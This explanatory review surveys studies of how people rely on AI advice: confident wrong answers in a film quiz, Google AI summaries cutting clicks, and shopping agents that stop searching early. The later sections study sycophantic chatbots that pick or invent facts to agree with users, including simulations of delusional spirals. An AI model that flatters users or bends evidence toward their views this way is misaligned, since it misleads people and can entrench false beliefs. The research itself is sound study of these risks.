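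Paying people to work without the AI is less promising than paying them for correct answers. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), 180 people tried to identify distorted pictures with AI advice. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. Another earned 3 pence, or 6 if they had chosen to solve the picture themselves. This bonus cut the share of suggestions people accepted outright from 51% to 13%, but accuracy fell slightly, from 64.3% to 63.2%. Many people chose to solve the picture and then entered the AI's answer anyway. A third group, who could earn a larger bonus but only on pictures where the AI's confidence was low, got 65.3% right.

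### Advice that appears unasked

In Study 4, 853 people took the quiz. Those in the AI groups saw a stored reply beside every question without asking for it, much as a search engine may show an AI summary above its results. Without payment, "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%, and correct answers fell from 27.1% to 7.2%. With payment, "I don't know" answers fell from 39% to 7%.

These results are close to those of Study 3, in which people had to ask for advice. The similarity isn't very surprising, because unpaid participants in Study 3 asked for advice on 88% of the questions, so displaying it automatically exposed people to only a little more of it. The two experiments can't show what happens to people who would seldom have consulted an AI but see its answers anyway.

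An older experiment found that web access had the opposite effect. According to the University of Waterloo's *Access to the Internet makes us less willing to say we know things*, Evan Risko and colleagues gave about 100 people general-knowledge questions, such as what the capital of France is. People were about 5% more likely to say they didn't know when they had access to the web.

In that experiment, people with web access who said "I don't know" then had to look up the answer, so saying it was how they found out. In the film quiz, people could see an answer before deciding whether to admit ignorance, and once they had seen it, they had little reason to. Both results make sense if people are more willing to say "I don't know" when it starts a search than when they have already been offered an answer.

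### Thirteen out of eighteen

The supplement to the film quiz includes replies from three stronger chatbots, collected in July 2026 to show that they invent answers too. All three failed on Monica's car, as Marcoccia and colleagues point out. But by the researchers' list of acceptable answers, ChatGPT and Gemini each got the other five questions right. Claude got three of those five right, and its other two answers were that the turtle is purple and that the pirates' ship has no single figurehead. Together the chatbots got 13 of 18 right. One reply per question gives only a rough idea of their accuracy, but they did far better than the model in the quiz, which failed almost every time.

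The same list accepts "a car", "green" and "a cat", which people could guess without having seen the films. So some of the correct answers that people lost by using the AI were probably guesses. For example, a participant who would have guessed that an Egyptian woman's pet was a cat might have copied "a falcon" instead.

The list also makes a few of the stored replies correct. One of the three replies about the turtle was "green", so someone who copied every reply would score about 6% on average. If they also shortened a reply about white football shirts with blue trim to "white", they would score 11%. Unpaid people with AI scored between 7.2% and 10.5%, about what they would score if they copied nearly everything.

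The subject is another limit, because film details matter to hardly anyone and a participant could lose at most 10 cents on a question. Marcoccia and colleagues expect the same effect in any field where an AI readily gives a confident answer, but they tested only questions about films. They also note that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as far when the advice is usually right.

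### When it makes sense to answer

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was usually wrong. But participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions the tool would get wrong, so the argument relies on hindsight.

Holstein and colleagues derive a rule for someone who must either accept an AI's answer or work one out. It is best to accept when

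AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

If a right answer wins 10 cents, a wrong one loses 10 cents, and a person values the effort of answering at 2 cents, the last term is 2 ÷ 20, or 10 percentage points. The person should then accept the AI's answer even if their own would be up to 10 points more likely to be right. With nothing at stake, accepting the AI's answer is the better choice if answering takes any effort at all.

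The film quiz adds a third option of suspending judgment for zero cents. Under the payment rule, answering pays more on average than suspending judgment whenever the answer's chance of being right is above 50%. In Study 2, paid participants with AI had an average confidence of 73.5. If that confidence had been accurate, answering would have earned them 4.7 cents per question, but they lost 6.4. Answering made sense given their confidence, but their confidence was too high.

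Some of that confidence was understandable. Many participants had probably found chatbots right about ordinary facts, and the procedure Marcoccia and colleagues describe gave them no feedback to show that this one was different. But the replies came without sources and concerned details that few people would write about. The stored replies also contradicted one another, so a second reply to the same question would often have exposed the problem.

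False confidence also made checking look less worthwhile than it was. Suppose a minute's search would have settled a paid question. Someone who is 73.5% sure of an answer expects the search to raise their chance of being right by 26.5 points, which is worth 5.3 cents, or about $3 an hour. But only 17.3% of the answers in that group were right, so the search would have been worth about 16.5 cents, or $10 an hour. On these assumptions, many paid participants stopped too early, although by their own estimate they had little reason to go on. Unpaid participants lost nothing by being wrong, so a search would have gained them only the answer to a trivial question, such as the colour of a turtle.

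If the advice had been as good as the three stronger chatbots', copying every answer would have earned about 4.4 cents per question. Someone who suspended judgment to be safe would have given up that money, which would have been under-reliance.

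## Google searches with and without an AI summary

People who search Google often get an AI answer they didn't ask for, like the participants in the last film-quiz experiment. Google launched these summaries, called AI Overviews, in 2024. They usually appear above the ordinary links and cite a few web pages. Someone who finds what they want in the summary has little reason to open a page, so researchers can use clicks to study whether summaries make people stop looking sooner, though clicks alone can't show whether they stop too soon.

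### An extension that removed the summary

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran a randomised experiment on people's everyday searches. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome as their only browser and Google as their main search engine. Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, scrolling and clicks for two weeks, between 7 January and 10 February 2026. The extension also put each person into one of three groups at random:

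- 396 people saw Google's results as usual.
- 374 people saw the same results without AI summaries.
- 295 people got AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, whenever they searched.

For the second group, the extension removed any summary as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Pages loaded in about two seconds with or without this step. In a survey at the end, more than 95% of people in the first two groups said they had noticed no change or weren't sure. This matters because participants who knew that something was missing might have clicked more to make up for it.

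The extension also recorded which searches would have produced a summary, so Agarwal and Sen could compare searches that showed a summary in the first group with searches that would have shown one in the second.

### Fewer visits to websites

AI summaries appeared on about 42% of searches according to the April 2026 draft of the paper, and 41% according to the June revision. PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes the revision in detail. The table uses the revised figures where available.

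| | Summary shown | Summary hidden | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.37 | 0.62 | June |
| Searches with no such click | 73% | 54% | June |
| Clicks per search, summary at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 | April |
| Clicks per search, summary lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 | April |
| Clicks per search, no summary triggered | 0.63 | 0.66 | April |

The summaries reduced clicks by 39.8% and raised the number of searches without a click by 34.5%. (In the April draft, the clicks were 0.38 and 0.61.) As a check on the method, the last row covers pages that the extension did not change, and the two groups behaved alike on them.

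Out of 100 searches that triggered an AI summary, 27 led to a website when people saw the summary and 46 when they didn't. So the summary replaced a visit in about 19 searches, and another 54 would have ended without a visit anyway. When people left the results page, they made a little under 1.4 clicks per search with or without the summary. The summary seems to affect whether people leave the page, but to have little effect on how many links they follow once they do.

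People who saw summaries didn't clearly search more to make up for the missing visits. They averaged 98 searches over the two weeks, compared with 93 in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, but its margin of error is about 17 searches, so summaries may still moderately increase or decrease the number of searches.

Summaries reduced clicks only when they appeared at the top of the page, as more than 87% did. Agarwal and Sen planned this comparison in advance, but Google decides where each summary goes. It may put a summary lower when the links serve the user better. If so, moving summaries down from the top might not bring the clicks back.

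Both groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5, with no measurable difference. Agarwal and Sen take this as evidence that summaries divert visits from publishers without improving the user's experience. That may be too harsh, since a summary that saves twenty seconds is useful but may not change someone's opinion of two weeks of searching. The ratings are also poor evidence that the answers were right, because people can be satisfied with a wrong answer.

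The results for AI Mode are only exploratory, because many people in that group removed the extension or installed another one to get around it. Those who stayed made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.53 in the group with ordinary Google (counting all searches, with or without a summary). They also rated their satisfaction more than a point lower. The people who disliked AI Mode most had probably left, and those who remained hadn't chosen to use it.

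### Browsing records from March 2025

*Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), an earlier analysis by the American survey organisation Pew Research Center, measured more directly how often people stopped browsing after a search. Pew tracked the browsing of 900 adults in March 2025. They ended their session after 26% of visits to a results page with an AI summary and 16% of visits to one without. When there was a summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits and a link inside the summary on 1%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits. Pew counted a session as ended if the person left the browser for at least five seconds, so switching to another program to write down the answer would also count.

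These figures can't show that the summaries caused people to stop, because Google doesn't add summaries at random. They appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types "what time is sunset today" wants one fact and will leave once they have it, while someone who types "facebook" is on the way to another site. They would behave differently even without summaries. Pew also had to repeat the searches in April to find out which ones produced a summary, so some people will have seen a different page from the one Pew recorded.

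Pew's researchers later compared searches while adjusting for their length and wording and for each person's habits (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*). The differences remained, but their size depended on the kind of search. For searches that weren't questions, the coefficients imply that the odds of ending the session were 61% to 78% higher with a summary, depending on the wording. For questions, they were 18% to 31% higher. People who typed a question were more likely to end the session even without a summary. The adjustment can't account for what people wanted to know or how hard it was to find, and Chapekis and colleagues make no causal claim.

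Google told Search Engine Journal that Pew's methodology was flawed and its set of searches "not representative of Search traffic". An unusual set of searches could distort the size of the gap, but Agarwal and Sen hid summaries at random in a different sample and also found fewer clicks when summaries appeared. Their experiment didn't report how often users ended their sessions, so it doesn't confirm Pew's figures for that.

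According to EMARKETER's *Google denies that AI Overviews harm referral traffic, but data says otherwise*, Google also said that total clicks to websites had stayed about the same from one year to the next and that their average quality had risen. Total clicks can stay the same while clicks per search fall, if people search more. In the experiment, people with summaries didn't search enough to make up the difference. Over two weeks, they made about 16 clicks from the affected searches, about 7.6 fewer than people without summaries.

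The experiment also gives little support to the claim about quality. If summaries mainly spared people useless visits, the remaining visits should have been longer and ended less often with the back button. PPC Land reports that the revised paper found no difference in visit length, use of the back button or the share of visits that ended within ten seconds. The visits that summaries prevented were probably much like those that remained, though people may read a page for several minutes and learn nothing that wasn't in the summary.

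### When the summary is wrong

Neither study recorded whether people ended up with the right answer, so neither can show that they stopped too soon.

In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), Bink, Risius and colleagues set up searches in which people could correct a wrong answer by reading further. They gave each person a working search engine and one of three medical questions, such as whether traction helps with low back pain. Of the two groups relevant here, 88 people saw only links, and 81 also saw a summary from an AI that had been instructed to give the wrong answer.

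| | Links only | Links and wrong summary |
|---|---|---|
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% |
| Answered correctly | 65.9% | 43.2% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 5.33 | 5.27 |

People with the wrong summary were right less often than the other group but just as confident. The share who opened any result was 21 percentage points lower, close to the 19-point drop in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. In both groups, people who opened any results opened about two, which fits the pattern in ordinary searches.

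Across the whole experiment, people who opened a result were also more likely to be right (62%) than those who didn't (40%). But people chose whether to open one, and the careful ones may have done better for other reasons. Ordinary results could mislead too. Two of the three treatments didn't work, yet extracts that only supported a treatment were about twice as common as extracts that only counted against it, and people clicked the supportive ones far more.

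As with Shaw and Nave's planted errors, the net effect depends on how often real summaries are wrong. The Decoder, a news site about AI, describes a test by the company Oumi in which AI Overviews were correct 91% of the time. At that rate, the 22.7-point loss from wrong summaries would average about 2 points across all summaries. Correct summaries would only have to raise accuracy by 2.2 points to offset this, or by just under 4 points if the true loss is at the top of its margin of error. This estimate is rough because Google's summaries may be wrong more often on medical questions.

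Checking the links doesn't always help, because in Oumi's test the linked pages didn't fully support 56% of the correct answers. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) describes an experiment in which 4,927 Americans saw answers taken from AI Overviews. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) reports that adding links to AI answers made people trust them more, even when the links were wrong or invented. Since people rarely click the links in a summary, few would discover the problem.

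### What people miss by stopping

Stopping a search early may not reduce accuracy when the AI answer is right. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people using AI search finished their tasks faster than people using ordinary search. Their decisions were about as accurate when the AI's information was reliable, but they over-relied on it when it wasn't.

People who read an AI summary may learn less about the subject. In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun report seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People who learned about a topic from an AI summary gained shallower knowledge than people who used web search, even when the core facts were the same. Melumad and Yun think this is because a ready-made summary spares people the work of finding and combining sources.

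In one of these experiments, 1,501 other people rated advice that participants had written after their searches. Without knowing where the advice came from, they rated the advice based on AI as less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy (infoDOCKET, 2025). This is good evidence that the advice itself differed. But advice with little detail can still be correct, and someone who only wants to know when to plant beans may not need to know enough to teach gardening.

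The web page a person would have opened can also be worse than the AI's answer. In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025), teachers rated answers to 100 questions that teachers in Sierra Leone had sent to an AI system. The raters didn't know whether an answer came from the AI or was text from one of the top five web results. On a five-point scale, they rated the AI answers 1.23 points higher for relevance and 1.12 points higher for helpfulness. A careful searcher could skip a bad page and try the next, but the people who clicked on results in Agarwal and Sen's experiment usually opened only one or two.

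Researchers disagree about how credible the sources cited in AI summaries are. Aral and colleagues ran 24,000 searches across 243 countries in 2024 and 2025 and found that AI answers were less varied than ordinary results and cited fewer highly credible sites and more unreliable ones. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 searches in March and April 2026 and found that the cited sites were more credible than the others on the first page of results. The searches and dates differ, so both findings may be correct. Aral and colleagues also argue that AI search hastens decisions and weakens scrutiny, but their own searches show only what the systems display, and they rely partly on Pew for evidence of what people do.

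Over a longer period, people who use AI may also explore more. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) found that people who started using language models went on to visit a wider range of websites and often combined the models with ordinary search. These people chose to start using AI, perhaps because they had more to look up. A summary could also end one search early and leave time for another.

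Spending longer on a search doesn't mean someone has looked more widely. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026), 362 people chose a live event in New York from a list of several thousand, with a chance of winning tickets to it. People who could search only by chatting with an AI took 3.6 minutes on average, compared with 2.8 for people using menus and a search box, and were less satisfied with their choice. Typing requests took up much of their effort, and they often picked one of the first suggestions. They also asked mainly for kinds of events they already had in mind, because they had no menu showing other kinds. People who wanted a particular artist or team did just as well with the chat as with menus. A third group had both tools and did about as well as those with menus alone, so the chat-only group did worse because it lacked menus rather than because it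 used AI.

### Leaving the search to an agent

Someone who asks an AI agent to do the shopping also lets it decide when to stop looking. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) tested such agents in simulated online shops where each request had exactly one best product. The agents bought it in 78.6% of runs when the shop was neutral, but in only 17.3% when the shop used common sales techniques such as sponsored listings and fees revealed late in the purchase. In the largest shop, with 2,112 products on 88 pages, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol found the best product in 90% of neutral runs and in none of the 50 runs with sales techniques. In all 50, it stopped on the first page and bought something that met the basic requirements. Li and colleagues call this *premature search closure*. The term fits here because a better product was available and the user had asked for the best.

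Stopping at the first acceptable options makes sense if their order is neutral, but a shop can exploit the habit by choosing what comes first. The user may never notice, because the laptop is under $1,000, as requested, and neither the user nor the agent opened the page with the cheaper one. When Li and colleagues made the agent write down the user's goal before browsing and check its choice before buying, its success rate in the largest shop rose from zero to 80%.

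## A number puzzle with a chatbot that agrees

A chatbot writes its reply after the user has said what they think, whereas a web page exists before anyone searches for it. The chatbot can therefore supply evidence that fits the user's idea, and all of it may be true. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied how such evidence affects people by giving them a number puzzle and a chatbot that chose the examples.

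### Three numbers and a hidden rule

The puzzle comes from Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to find it. They wrote down sets of three numbers, learned after each whether it followed the rule, and announced an answer when they felt sure. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". Most students thought of something narrower, such as "going up in twos", tried sets like 8, 10, 12 and heard "yes" each time.

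Only six students got the rule right on their first attempt. They had tried eight sets on average, while the 22 who first announced a wrong rule had tried fewer than four. Those 22 stopped testing too early, since a set such as 1, 2, 10 would have exposed the mistake.

*Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) calls this habit of trying cases that should fit one's idea a *positive test strategy*, and argues that it often works well. For example, an astronomer looking for planets does well to start with the stars she expects to have them. The strategy fails in Wason's puzzle because every set that goes up in twos also obeys the broader rule.

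Batista and Griffiths changed the rule to "all three numbers are even" and had the chatbot, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, supply the sets. Their 557 participants first saw 2, 4, 6, wrote down what they thought the rule was, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. The chatbot then showed them two more sets, and they answered again after each.

The change of roles matters because people could no longer try sets of their own. Klayman and Ha point out that when the rule is "three even numbers", someone who believes it is "going up in twos" can discover the mistake by trying 1, 3, 5 and hearing "no". In the new version, people saw only the chatbot's sets, which all obeyed the true rule, so they depended entirely on which sets it chose.

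| Chatbot | How it chose the sets | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming | to fit the person's guess, such as 8, 10, 12 for "going up in twos" | 8.4% |
| Default | no instructions about choosing | 5.9% |
| Agreeable | no instructions about choosing, but told to praise the person's thinking | 11.8% |
| Disconfirming | to contradict the guess, such as 2, 8, 14 | 14.1% |
| Random | from a fixed list of random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% |

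An answer counted as right only if it said that the numbers had to be even and nothing else. "Even numbers going up in twos" and "any three numbers" were both wrong. Another AI model sorted the answers.

People who saw random sets found the rule five times as often as people with the default chatbot. The difference of 23.6 percentage points has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Batista and Griffiths had not planned this comparison. More people dropped out of the random group than out of the others, but even if every dropout had failed, roughly a quarter would still have found the rule.

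The planned comparisons are weaker. The disconfirming chatbot, which had instructions to contradict people, beat the default by 8.2 points. That difference is significant only on a one-sided test, and the disconfirming chatbot's lead over the confirming one could be due to chance. Batista and Griffiths also conclude that the default and confirming chatbots were equivalent, but their test allowed for a gap of up to 11.9 points, which is larger than the 8.2-point gap between the default and disconfirming chatbots.

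Contradiction may have helped so little because it can rule out one wrong idea but not similar ones. The set 2, 8, 14 rules out "going up in twos" but not "going up in equal steps". A random set such as 40, 6, 22 rules out both ascending order and equal spacing. Two random sets also contain six even numbers, which would happen only once in 64 times if the rule allowed any whole numbers.

People with the agreeable chatbot did no worse than people with the default one, so flattery doesn't seem to have kept them from finding the rule. This fits *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which attributes people's extra certainty to one-sided facts and their enjoyment to validation. The default chatbot's examples may not have been flattery either. In *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), eleven language models worked on puzzles like Wason's on their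 own, and they too mostly proposed sets that fitted their current guess. A model that continues 2, 4, 6 with 8, 10, 12 may just be continuing the pattern, though the user gets the same unhelpful example either way.

### Confidence that nothing corrected

Batista and Griffiths measured the change in confidence by subtracting each person's first rating from their last. On average, confidence rose by 5.4 points with the default chatbot and by 9.5 with the confirming one. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and by 56.8 with random sets.

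Ratings could not go below zero, so given the last figure, the random group must have started at 56.8 or higher on average. Everyone had seen the same three numbers at that point, and people had been assigned to chatbots by chance. The default group therefore probably started at a similar level and ended above 60, even though fewer than 6% of its members had the right rule.

Most of their overconfidence was therefore already present after a single set of numbers, before the chatbot had chosen anything. The default chatbot increased it slightly, but its larger effect was to leave it uncorrected, when two random sets would have removed most of it. Those random sets may even have made some people too doubtful. If everyone who found the rule had stayed as confident as before, the others would have had to lose about 80 points of confidence each.

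The experiment shows what people would have believed if they had stopped looking after three sets. Because it fixed the number of sets, we can't tell when they would have chosen to stop.

### Evidence that would look the same either way

Batista and Griffiths explain the result with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that an idea is true divided by the chance that it is false:

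new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the idea is true ÷ chance of this evidence if it is false)

The part in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. Evidence supports an idea only if the ratio is above 1.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that the rule is "even numbers going up in twos", so her odds are 1. The chatbot shows her 8, 10, 12. She assumes that it picks at random from all the sets that obey the rule, in which case a set like this is likelier if she is right. She treats it as 1.6 times likelier, and does the same for four more examples of the kind. Her odds become

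1 × 1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6 = 10.5

which is a probability of 10.5 ÷ 11.5, or 91%. Along the way her belief has risen to 62%, 72%, 80% and 87%.

But the chatbot was choosing sets to fit her guess. It would have shown her 8, 10, 12 whether the rule was "even numbers going up in twos" or "all even", so the correct ratio is 1, and multiplying by 1 five times leaves her at 50%. She applied Bayes' rule correctly, and her only mistake was her assumption about where the examples came from.

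A ratio of 1.6 is low for someone who makes that assumption. If the numbers run from 2 to 100, only 48 sets of even numbers go up in twos, while 125,000 sets are simply all even. A random pick is therefore about 2,600 times as likely to be 8, 10, 12 under the narrow rule as under the broad one, so a single example should convince her. Real participants updated much less. If the default group started at 60, its rise of 5.4 points corresponds to a ratio of about 1.12 for each of the two new sets. Perhaps people partly discounted the examples, or some didn't fit their guesses.

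A confirming example can rule out some rules, as 8, 10, 12 rules out "numbers below 7". It can't show whether the true rule is broader than the guess, because a broader rule would also allow that set. Klayman and Ha call such a result an "ambiguous verification".

Batista and Griffiths prove that under these conditions people's beliefs don't get closer to the truth on average, even as each person becomes surer. For example, 100 people might each think two ideas are equally likely, when only one is true. Fifty mention the true idea to the chatbot and fifty the false one, and each person gets five examples that fit the idea they mentioned. Half end up 91% sure of the true idea and half 91% sure of the false one, so the average belief in the true idea is still 50%.

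The same thing can happen outside a puzzle when a question assumes its answer. People who wonder about coffee often search for "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine health effects", and read the list of risks as if it were a fair sample of caffeine's effects.

### How belief can spiral

The argument so far applies to a user whose idea stays fixed. In a long conversation, the chatbot's replies change what the user says next, which changes later replies. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models this loop to explain cases like that of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe, after weeks of talking to a chatbot, that he was trapped in a false universe.

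In one of their illustrations, a user wonders whether vaccines are safe. They are, but she starts at 50%. Each simulated conversation has 100 rounds, and each round has four steps:

1. She states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
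3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π, it gives whichever reply most strengthens the opinion she has just stated, and makes one up if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it correctly.
4. She revises her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the reply was an honest random pick.

Each reply shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5 (3/5 ÷ 2/5), towards either the truth or the falsehood. If she gets twelve more misleading replies than sound ones, the odds are about 130 to 1 in favour of the falsehood. Chandra and colleagues call it a "catastrophic" spiral if she ever reaches 99% certainty in the falsehood, even if she later recovers.

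With an honest chatbot, her chance of ever falling twelve behind is (2/3)^12, or 0.8%. If every reply is sycophantic, the chance is 50%, because the replies no longer depend on the facts. For example, if she says early on that vaccines are dangerous, the chatbot supports her, which makes her more likely to say it again.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each of eleven values of π and found significantly more spirals even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. They also tested a chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused fewer spirals at every level, so responding to the user's opinion does harm beyond that done by false statements alone.

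It is hard to say what value of π would be realistic. Chandra and colleagues suggest 50% to 70%, based on tests of language models by Fanous and colleagues. Batista and Griffiths report from the same work that models gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 14.7% of cases, so the harmful share may be much smaller. Researchers at AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that models became more sycophantic the more certain the user sounded. A fixed π could therefore understate the feedback.

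### True statements only, and a user who knows

Stopping the chatbot from making things up helps in the model, but a sycophantic chatbot can still agree with the user by choosing between two true facts. If she says that vaccines are dangerous, at least one of the two facts supports her 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), compared with 40% for a fact picked at random. If she says that they are safe, the percentages are 84% and 60%.

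While she leans towards the truth, she therefore gets better evidence than an honest chatbot would give her. Once her belief in the truth drops below about 29%, more than half of the replies mislead her. Three more misleading replies than sound ones are enough to bring her to that point. These settings imply that a chatbot that always flatters and never lies would eventually make about 15% of users nearly certain of the falsehood. That is far below 50%, but about twenty times the rate for an honest chatbot.

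Chandra and colleagues then let the user know exactly how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies, but not π, the share of replies that are sycophantic. She estimates π from the conversation while also judging whether vaccines are safe. If the chatbot agrees with her suspiciously often, she discounts what it tells her, and her confidence that vaccines are safe stays near 50%. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still significantly more common than with an honest chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. At 60% and above they became less common again, because she soon noticed the sycophancy.

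The remaining risk must be small because this user understands the chatbot correctly. When she is 99% sure of something, she is wrong only about once in a hundred times. Averaged over the values of π she considers possible, at most one conversation in 99 can make her that sure of the falsehood. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates matter at scale, and quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. Their point holds only if real users resemble the simulated one.

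Combining the two remedies did not remove the effect. For a user who knows about sycophancy, true facts chosen to please her caused more spirals than invented ones, probably because the sycophancy is harder to detect.

### From the model to people

The simulation proves that a sycophantic chatbot can lead someone into a false belief even if they reason without mistakes. Chandra and colleagues also treat their ideal user as an upper limit on how well people could resist. That doesn't follow, because someone who ignores everything the chatbot says learns nothing from it but can't be led into a false belief by it either. The simulated user also can't consult other sources, such as a doctor, a newspaper or a sceptical relative.

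The result also depends on the starting belief of 50%. Someone who starts there needs twelve more misleading replies than sound ones to become 99% sure of the false-universe idea, while someone who starts at one in a million needs 46. The more doubtful person would also rarely mention the idea, so the chatbot would have few chances to agree with it. The model therefore fits someone undecided about vaccines better than it fits Torres.

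The number puzzle tests one step in the loop, the claim that people learn less from examples chosen to fit their guess. Nobody spiralled during the puzzle, and three rounds were too few for anyone to do so.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines real conversations that went badly wrong. It covers 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, and more than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. But the study included only logs that showed delusional thinking and had no ordinary conversations for comparison, so we can't tell from this figure whether these chatbots were unusually sycophantic.

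In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed logs from 19 people to see which messages predicted later delusional ones. Their statistical model fitted better when it let the chatbot's messages influence the user's, but the strongest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones. Chandra and colleagues' model leaves out this last influence, because its chatbot draws new facts in every round and responds only to the latest opinion. Mehta and colleagues stress that prediction over time doesn't establish cause. For instance, a week without sleep could make both the person's messages and the chatbot's stranger throughout.

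Experiments on warnings come closest to testing users who know that a chatbot tends to agree with them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted it slightly less than people without a banner did, but were about as sure they were right and no more willing to make peace. The estimates don't rule out a small benefit from the warning, of up to a fifth of a standard deviation. All the participants used the sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much influence it had that a warning could remove.

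Knowing about sycophancy thus protected the simulated user far better than the banner seems to have protected people. Unlike the simulated user, which knows exactly what to look for, real users can misread the signs. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), many people who noticed a difference between a more and a less sycophantic chatbot attributed it to how they had written their own questions.

Some warnings do work. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that people were less persuaded by a chatbot after learning that its purpose was to persuade them. People may find that kind of warning easier to use than one about sycophancy, which requires them to distrust their own opinion rather than the chatbot's. Sycophantic language also doesn't always distort decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), advice from a measurably sycophantic model made people's choices more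 alike on average, and more accurate where there was a correct answer.

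## Thirty decisions taken with and without a chatbot

In the number puzzle, the chatbot's examples were the only evidence people had. But people deciding how much money to save or give away already have their own reasons, and even a flattering adviser may mention one they have missed. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, revised in October 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether a chatbot pushes people further in the direction they were already leaning.

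In the study, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions, drawn at random from a set of 30. The decisions included splitting $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, estimating a tax bill, and sharing $3 with a stranger. All 30 came from an earlier project by other economists, so the researchers had little room to choose tasks that would favour a particular result.

### A leaning, a chat and a choice

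In one of the tasks, people decided how many counting jobs to take on. Each job meant counting the 1s in a table of 64 digits and paid 25 cents, up to a limit of 20 jobs. After reading the rules, each person clicked a button to show whether they were leaning towards more jobs or fewer. What happened next depended on chance:

- Some went straight to their final choice.
- Some first talked to an ordinary chatbot, which had instructions to be friendly and brief.
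- Some first talked to a more sycophantic version, which also had instructions to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

Each participant experienced all three conditions across their ten decisions. The chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Each conversation opened with a ready-made message stating which way the person was leaning, and few people edited it. The conversations lasted two and a half to four minutes.

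One participant who was leaning towards more jobs got the ordinary chatbot. It agreed that more jobs would earn more money, but warned that counting gets tedious and calculated that 20 jobs would take 20 to 40 minutes and pay $5. The participant settled on 10. Another participant, who was leaning towards fewer jobs, got the more sycophantic version. It called the idea sensible and agreed that the work was draining, and the participant settled on 4.

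To measure the effect, Conlon and Schwardmann compared the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Suppose that, without a chatbot, people leaning towards more jobs choose 13 on average and people leaning towards fewer choose 7, a gap of 6. The chatbot has made choices *diverge* if the averages after a chat are 14 and 6, and *converge* if they are 12 and 8. Because the tasks used dollars, hours and percentages, they expressed each gap in standard deviations of the choices people made without a chatbot.

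### One-sided advice and closer choices

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. Another AI model went through the transcripts and counted 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Research assistants who rated a sample of the conversations agreed with that model's coding slightly more often than with one another.

Despite this, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap of 1.03 without a chatbot. Every row of the table after the first gives the change in standard deviations compared with having no chatbot, with margins of error between 0.04 and 0.08.

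| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of arguments on the user's side | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between choices | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Gap between beliefs about which side was right | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Size of errors, where there was a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Confidence, where there was a correct answer | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| Confidence, where there was none | +0.13 | +0.20 |

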